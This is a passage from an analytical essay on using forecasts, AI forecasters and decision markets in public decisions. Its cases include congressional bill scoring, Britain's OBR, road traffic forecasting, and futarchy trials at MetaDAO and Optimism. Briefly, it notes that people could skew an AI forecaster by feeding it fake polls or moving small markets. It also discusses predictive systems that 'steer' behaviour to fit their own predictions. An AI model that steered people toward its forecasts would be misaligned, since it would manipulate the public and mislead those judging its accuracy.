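If the council used an AI forecaster that took no bets, the car-park owner would have no price to move and the clerk would have no winnings to collect. Nobody would threaten a journalist over a bet lost to it. These are strong reasons to prefer AI forecasters to betting markets for small public decisions, though gamblers could still bet on the same events elsewhere.

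The owner would still gain from a misleading forecast and could try to influence what the AI reads. AI forecasters search the news and often rely on market prices, so a fake poll or a few thousand dollars bet in a small market could also affect their forecasts. But AI can also make markets harder to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices recovered by 47% within a week if the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% if it didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that traders are less likely to trust a distorted price when they have an independent estimate, which an $8 AI forecast could provide.

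The problem of forecasts changing outcomes could get worse if a market's many small traders all consult the same AI model, because they may then act more like one large trader.

A mistake in one forecast can spread, as probably happened on the night of the 2018 American elections. The website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that American government bond yields rose briefly too. Someone who checked the forecast against the betting odds would have found that they agreed, but the forecast had probably influenced the odds.

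The same could happen if many institutions relied on a few AI models. Suppose a bank, a landlord and a bus company each ask whether shops in the centre will survive the charge. If they use independent forecasters, each with a 10% chance of wrongly predicting that the shops will close, the chance that all three make this mistake is 1 in 1,000. If they all use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. Acting on the wrong forecast, the bank would refuse loans, the landlord would find other tenants and the bus company would cut its service. The shops might then close, which would make the forecast look correct.

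Wide use also makes errors harder to detect. In the first referendum example, the honest forecast was 50%. If the forecaster publishes 60% by mistake and everyone sees it, support rises to 56%, so she appears to be wrong by only 4 points. If only a tenth of residents see it, support rises to 50.6% and she appears to be wrong by 9.4 points.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, in which a system gets better at predicting people's behavior, and steering, in which it changes that behavior to match its predictions. Both can raise an accuracy score, so the score alone doesn't show which one happened. They call a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions "performative power".

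A council could estimate this power before it published a forecast of the referendum. It could show the forecast to a random sample of residents, ask how they would vote, and compare their answers with those of a second sample who hadn't seen it. If the answers were similar, publication would probably do little harm. If they differed a lot, the council could delay the forecast until after the vote, or publish what would happen under each expectation residents might have about the result.

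## What happened where forecasts already guide public decisions

No country chooses its laws by decision market, but governments have tied budgets and road building to official forecasts for decades. Since 2023, some blockchain organisations have used markets to decide how to spend their money. In some of these cases, people lost the power to make a decision, control over their aims or the chance to take part, and in several of them politicians or protesters resisted.

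### Scoring bills in Congress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974, estimates how much each major bill would add to the federal deficit, usually over ten years. It compares a forecast of revenue and spending under the bill with a baseline, which is a forecast without the bill. Legislators call the difference the bill's score.

The CBO can't block a bill, but the Senate's rules give its scores some force. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opponents who want to keep debating. Under a procedure called reconciliation, a budget bill needs only a simple majority if it doesn't increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers. Legislators write bills to meet this condition. In 2001 and 2017, for example, Republicans gave large tax cuts an expiry date.

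Scores also influence debate. In March 2017, the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. Opponents often cited the number, but the House of Representatives passed a revised version in May before the CBO had scored it. The effort then failed in the Senate, so the estimate can't be checked against what happened.

Most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's standard baseline, which it had used for 40 years according to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025), assumes that laws expire on schedule. Extending the tax cuts would therefore count as a cost, which Ritz and Kilander (2025) of the Progressive Policy Institute put at about $4.6 trillion over ten years. Senate Republicans wanted to use a "current policy" baseline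 instead, which assumes that the tax cuts continue.

Suppose a country collects $4,000 billion a year and would collect $4,400 billion once a tax cut expires. Extending the cut would keep revenue at $4,000 billion. That costs $400 billion a year compared with current law, under which the cut expires, and nothing compared with current policy, under which it continues.

In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) scored the Senate's tax bill against two baselines, current law and current policy. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted one of the baselines to reflect current tax policy. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports that the bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits against current law but reduce them by $507.6 billion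 against current policy. The choice of baseline therefore changed the estimate by about $3.8 trillion. For the final law, Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports a cost of $3.4 trillion against current law and a saving of $366 billion against current policy.

Ritz and Kilander report that in April, Republicans dropped their plan to argue for the new baseline before the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on its rules. Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* explains that the rule on long-term deficits doesn't specify a baseline, and that the Budget Committee's chair generally settles questions of budget maths. The chair chose current policy as the baseline, and Republican senators voted down a Democratic attempt to get the parliamentarian's opinion. Some Republicans were uneasy, including Senator Bill Cassidy, who told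 Roll Call that "sometimes you don't open Pandora's box, even if you can".

Congress, not the CBO, decided on the tax cuts. A majority wanted them and passed them without having to dispute any revenue forecast. A town that bound itself to a forecast could get around it in the same way. If the council's rule allowed only policies that improve on the baseline, whoever chose the baseline could decide whether the £5 charge passed.

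Scoring has had more effect on what legislators aim for, because costs left out of the score are easier to ignore. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that the law costs $4.1 trillion with interest, and would cost $5 trillion if Congress made ten of its temporary provisions permanent. Legislators who expect to renew those provisions can therefore vote for a bill that looks $858 billion cheaper than the one they have in mind. CBO (2026) explains that the usual score also leaves out interest and any effects on the size of the economy, although the agency later published an estimate that includes both.

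Senators went further in 2026. Their budget plan exempted a coming reconciliation bill from two limits on deficits and let the Budget Committee's chair waive another, according to CRFB's *What's in the Senate FY 2026 Budget Resolution?* The public still got an estimate of $72 billion, or $94 billion with interest, according to CRFB's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion*, but fewer rules depended on the estimate.

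### Britain's margin for error

British governments made their own budget forecasts until 2010, when the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over. The OBR forecasts whether the government will meet its fiscal rules, the limits it sets on its own borrowing and debt. Ministers may reject a forecast if they explain why to Parliament. They may also change the rules, and have done so many times.

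In October 2024, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that Rachel Reeves, the chancellor (finance minister), would meet her main budget rule with £9.9 billion to spare. The rule required tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. By March 2025, the forecast showed a shortfall of £4.1 billion. Reeves cut planned spending, including health and disability benefits, until the margin was £9.9 billion again. When the OBR judged that the benefit cuts would save less than ministers had claimed, ministers added more cuts within days.

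Even with Reeves's cuts, the OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 54%. If its errors follow a bell curve, a 54% chance means the margin was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so one standard deviation was about £99 billion. By the same calculation, the £4.1 billion shortfall without the cuts would have meant a 48% chance, so they raised the chance by about six percentage points.

Many people who would have lost benefits had no reason to care whether that chance was 48% or 54%. The government had other arguments for reform, such as helping people into work, but the timing and size of the cuts followed the forecast. A debate about what disabled people needed became partly a debate about a margin in 2029–30, which is a loss of control over aims.

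More than 120 Labour MPs then backed an attempt to block their own government's benefits bill, and in July ministers removed the cuts to Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The forecast had strongly influenced the chancellor, but the government still needed a majority in Parliament to pass the cuts.

In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast for annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1%. This took about £16 billion off expected tax revenue, though higher wages and prices offset the loss. Reeves raised taxes by £26 billion and increased her margin against her fiscal rule to £22 billion, which the OBR said gave her a 59% chance of meeting the rule. Soon afterwards, the OBR revealed that its forecast before these measures had shown a £4.2 billion surplus. Opponents accused Reeves of exaggerating the problem, and she replied that she had needed a larger margin.

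Critics, including the International Monetary Fund, had argued that testing the rules twice a year against such a small margin made policy unstable. The government decided that from 2026 the OBR would formally test them only once a year, at the autumn Budget. This should reduce hasty cuts, but a chancellor who misses the rule by £4 billion in November will still be under pressure to find £4 billion. Small changes in the forecast would matter less under a rule written in probabilities. If Reeves had needed to act only when her chance of meeting the rule fell below 40%, she could have waited until the shortfall reached about £25 billion. But chancellors might get used to running just inside the limit.

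Like Congress, British governments have learned which promises improve the forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, which for years was that fuel duty would rise with inflation. Chancellors froze or cut the duty at every Budget from 2011 to 2024, but the increases planned for later years kept making the forecasts look better.

Ignoring the forecaster altogether can hurt a government. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The government's borrowing costs jumped, and Truss resigned within weeks. The missing forecast was only part of the cause, because the tax cuts themselves alarmed investors. A 2024 law now requires an OBR assessment of any major tax or spending plan. Much of the OBR's authority comes from the fact that investors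 would react badly if ministers dismissed it, which Parliament cannot change by a vote.

### Roads that fill up

British road planners used to forecast traffic and then build enough road to carry it, an approach critics called "predict and provide". In 1989 the Department of Transport forecast that traffic would grow by 83 to 142% between 1988 and 2025, and the government announced a large road-building programme.

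The approach is flawed because its forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Suppose 20,000 vehicles a day use a road, and planners who expect 30% growth widen it to carry 26,000. Journeys get faster, so some people drive further, give up the train or take jobs in another town. If this adds 4,000 vehicles to the expected 26,000, the road will have 30,000 a day and be congested again. The next planners will start from 30,000 and may recommend another lane. If nobody had widened the road, delays might have kept traffic well below 26,000.

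In 1994 the government's Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment concluded in *Trunk Roads and the Generation of Traffic* that new roads lead to extra traffic, probably quite extensively. Phil Goodwin, a transport researcher on the committee, summarised the evidence in *Empirical Evidence on Induced Traffic* (1996). Traffic on 151 improved roads was on average 10.4% higher than forecasts that left out this extra traffic. It was also 16.4% higher than forecast on 85 alternative routes that the improvements should have relieved. Goodwin estimated that an average road improvement increases traffic by about 10% in the short run and 20% in the long run.

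These errors made roads look like better investments than they were. Planners had assumed that the same number of vehicles would travel with or without a new road, so every driver would save time. Extra traffic reduces that saving, especially where roads are already crowded.

The national forecasts, by contrast, were too high. By 2024, traffic had grown by less than 50% since 1988, below the lowest forecast of 83%. This may be partly because governments built fewer roads than they had planned, so the gap doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would have been if all the planned roads had been built.

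Ministers kept the final decision on each road, but objectors lost much of their chance to question it. At a public inquiry into two motorways near Birmingham in the 1970s, objectors asked to cross-examine officials about the national traffic forecasts, and the inspector refused. After the inquiry the department adopted new methods that predicted slower growth, but the minister declined to reopen it. In *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that both decisions were fair. Most of the judges thought the forecasting method was too close to national policy for a local inquiry to examine. Objectors could still dispute the route, but not whether there would be enough traffic to need a motorway.

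Opposition moved outside the inquiries, and protesters occupied the routes of new roads at Twyford Down in 1992 and Newbury in 1996. The government built both roads but cut back the national road programme in the mid-1990s, partly to save money.

Planners have since tried to reverse the order. In *Guidance for transport planning and policymaking in the face of an uncertain future*, Glenn Lyons and Cody Davidson (2016) proposed "decide and provide", in which a community first decides what sort of place it wants, then looks for transport policies that would achieve this in several possible futures. National traffic projections now cover a range of scenarios, and the 2022 projections showed growth of 8% to 54% between 2025 and 2060. Since December 2024, England's national planning policy has called for a "vision-led" approach to transport in new developments.

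This lets the community set the aims again, but it makes wishful thinking easier. A developer might avoid paying for a new junction by presenting a vision in which residents mostly cycle. Planners still need a forecast of how residents will actually travel, and later a count of the cars. In the town, councillors could decide to halve the number of cars in the centre, ask an AI forecaster which measures would achieve that, and check the traffic every year.

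### Companies run by markets

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used decision markets since November 2023 to decide which proposals to adopt. It measures success by the price of its own token, a tradable asset somewhat like a share. A proposal passes if traders price the token sufficiently higher with the proposal than without it.

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 such decisions at nine organisations by early 2025, and 10,318 trades since May 2024, averaging $219. One organisation attracted 1,648 participants, though some may have hoped to qualify for free tokens. Participation elsewhere was mostly low, partly because some groups still held ordinary votes alongside the markets. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

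Many of the decisions were simple financial ones. Pine Analytics, in *The Bull Case for $META*, found that markets nearly always approved plans to buy back tokens that were trading for less than the organisation's assets were worth. They generally approved spending requests and rejected attempts to buy tokens cheaply. In October 2025, for example, MetaDAO's market turned down a plan to sell $6 million of tokens to two investment firms at a discount of roughly 30%. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that traders exchanged almost $879,000 on the question. The traders protected existing holders, but it takes little foresight to see that selling new tokens at a large discount hurts them.

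By early 2026, five of the first nine tokens launched through MetaDAO had fallen in price, three had risen and one was flat. Somebody who put the same amount into each would still have made a 194% profit, because the three that rose gained so much. Pine Analytics recommends MetaDAO's token to investors, so it has reason to emphasise the profit. We can't tell from the prices whether markets chose better than a vote would have.

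The hardest decision concerned Ranger Finance, a trading company that had raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Some token holders accused its team of misrepresenting the business's performance. In March, the market approved a proposal to close the company's treasury and return more than $5 million to token holders. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding* reports that the company later shut down with employees and suppliers unpaid. Ranger's co-founder blamed the liquidation for disrupting the budget, though the company was already short of money and had also been hurt by a theft at another trading platform.

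Returning the money may have been right for investors who believed they had been misled. But the market's measure was the token price, which did not account for unpaid wages. In a liquidation, staff and suppliers normally have a claim before shareholders. The town's early-shift workers could be in the same position as Ranger's staff if the index left them out.

Futarchy may have displaced little collective choice in these organisations, because ordinary voting in similar ones is very unequal. Members usually have one vote for each token and can lend their votes to a delegate. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 blockchain organisations and found that the largest delegate typically controls about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest about 98%. A market at least lets an outsider with good information make money by opposing a powerful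 delegate. The same market would displace much more collective choice in a town where everybody has one vote.

### The Optimism trial

In 2025 another blockchain organisation, Optimism, compared futarchy with its usual method of awarding grants. A market and Optimism's grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each winner received 100,000 Optimism tokens. The grants were meant to increase the money that users deposit in the projects' applications on Optimism's network.

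Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part, after organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten had never been involved in Optimism's decisions before, so participation widened. Participants made 5,898 trades using play money.

The market and the council agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. However, one project accounted for most of the difference, and the council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all the projects chosen. Each side picked only three projects that the other didn't, so luck could easily explain the result.

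The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the market's five projects to gain about $239 million, but a comment on the report put the actual gain at about $31 million. Play money may have encouraged the optimism, since traders lost nothing by overestimating. A participant who commented on *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* said that teams could easily coordinate votes for their own projects. The market and the council both favoured a project that gained nothing under the official definition, apparently because people had misunderstood what would count.

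The market had another weakness, which better traders wouldn't have fixed. Organisers asked how much each project would grow if it received a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. Suppose one project would gain $50 million with a grant and $49 million without, while another would gain $10 million with a grant and $2 million without. The market would fund the first, though the grant would do eight times as much for the second. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found a pattern consistent with this. Projects that won grants seemed to grow faster, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once analysts accounted for their earlier growth.

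The council was also a weak benchmark for the market. A commenter writing on behalf of some of its members said they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet and had left some votes blank. Optimism's staff replied that the council had been free to collect the usual information. The commenter suggested comparing the market with a random choice from the list, which would better test whether traders knew anything useful.

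### Why markets may need gatekeepers

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay posted on an Ethereum research forum in August 2026, argues that markets like MetaDAO's can't run safely without human reviewers. Most of its examples involve people who make proposals in order to take money from the organisation.

In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for work that nobody needs. A token would be worth $1.00 if the proposal failed and $0.98 if it passed, but the rules require a price of $1.02 for it to pass. The consultant buys tokens in the market for passing until the price reaches $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000 on the tokens and gains $1 million from the proposal. Traders would have to sell 25 million tokens before the scheme stopped being profitable, and many holders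 won't sell because they want to keep their investment. If the proposal fails, the trades are void and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

In another example, the market works as intended and still produces a bad decision. A company that helps people trade the token asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its support otherwise. The threat lowers the token's expected value to $0.965 if the proposal fails. If it passes, the token would be worth $0.99, which is more than 2% higher, so the payment is approved. A council could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which isn't possible under a rule that always picks the higher price.

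The essay recommends that people review proposals before trading begins and reject those that are vague or contain threats. Its author recognises that reviewers could then block honest proposals and let their own bad ones through.

One reader doubted that this danger would arise in practice. The reader argued that if a proposal took 2% of an organisation's money, traders would expect more such losses and cut the token's price by much more than 2%, so the proposal would be rejected. The author replied that every proposal faces the same test, so approving a bad one needn't make the next one more likely to pass. The essay's numbers are invented, and it doesn't document any real thefts of this kind.

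In practice, MetaDAO already has gatekeepers. Blockworks' *Token Transparency MetaDAO* states that all decisions go through the market, but that any three members of a small group of keyholders can remove or cancel proposals and upgrade the software. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. The same document lists Hanson as a paid adviser whose tokens equaled 0.1% of the supply when the market approved the deal, so he has a financial interest in the leading trial of his idea.

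A town would have an easier choice, because it already has elected councillors who could review proposals and lose their seats if they abused the power. But councillors who can decide which proposals reach the market, and cancel them afterwards, keep much of the authority that futarchy would take from them.

### AI and lawmaking in the Emirates

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and revise laws. The plan was to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so the system could track each law's effects and suggest amendments. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June 2025 the government announced that an AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

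In both announcements, the AI system is an adviser, and ministers would still approve the laws. The advice's influence will depend on how often they reject it. The public can judge its quality only if the government publishes the system's predictions for each law alongside the results. How quickly laws pass is a poor measure of that quality, because bad laws can also pass quickly.

We can't learn from the Emirates whether AI would crowd out an elected legislature's choices, because elected politicians there already had little power. Half the members of the Federal National Council are appointed, a limited electorate chooses the rest, and the council is mainly advisory. AI might even help residents if it detected that a law was hurting them. In a democracy, the same system would compete with committees, hearings and opposition parties, which often exist to slow bills down.

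### What the public thinks

Some voters would welcome less politics in government. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani (2022) surveyed citizens in nine European democracies and found widespread support for expertise, for leaders better qualified than ordinary people, and for keeping party politics out of decisions. People with these attitudes were distinct from populists, who put more trust in ordinary people, but the two groups overlapped, partly because both distrust politicians.

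This fits the Tony Blair Institute's hope that forecasts could make government more legitimate. But people who want experts in charge may want honest and competent officials rather than numerical forecasts. A survey question about experts also leaves out what the respondent would lose.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the combined arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, and tended to see AI alone as illegitimate.

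The experiment supports using forecasts as advice, although even advice from AI seemed to leave citizens with less influence. But participants were judging a description, with no record of good or bad decisions to go by. Their views might change after a disaster, or after several years in which an AI forecaster had clearly done better than the politicians.

Other polls suggest that results depend heavily on the wording. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. The question gave people a chance to judge their politicians, and many may have answered on that basis.

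### The missing comparison

Only the Optimism trial compared forecasts with another way of making the same decisions, and its comparison was weak. Nobody knows how Reeves would have treated disability benefits without an OBR forecast, since investors would still have worried about British debt. Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts either, because governments often set up independent forecasters after a financial crisis, when they would be cutting spending anyway.

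The forecasters in these cases were also slower than today's AI, and several were clearly inaccurate. More accurate forecasts could carry more authority. If the OBR's typical error were half as large, the cuts of March 2025 would have raised the chance of meeting the rule by about 11 percentage points instead of six, and rebels would have found the forecast harder to dismiss. Cheap forecasts could also have helped the rebels, who could have ordered an estimate for every alternative they thought of instead of waiting for the government to submit an alternative to the OBR.

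Decision markets also operate on a smaller scale than governments. Galaxy found $50.5 million under their control in October 2026, less than a mid-sized British city spends in a year. A more useful trial would randomly choose 20 of 40 town councils to receive AI forecasts for two years, then compare the two groups on how often members changed their minds, which aims they discussed and who came to the hearings.
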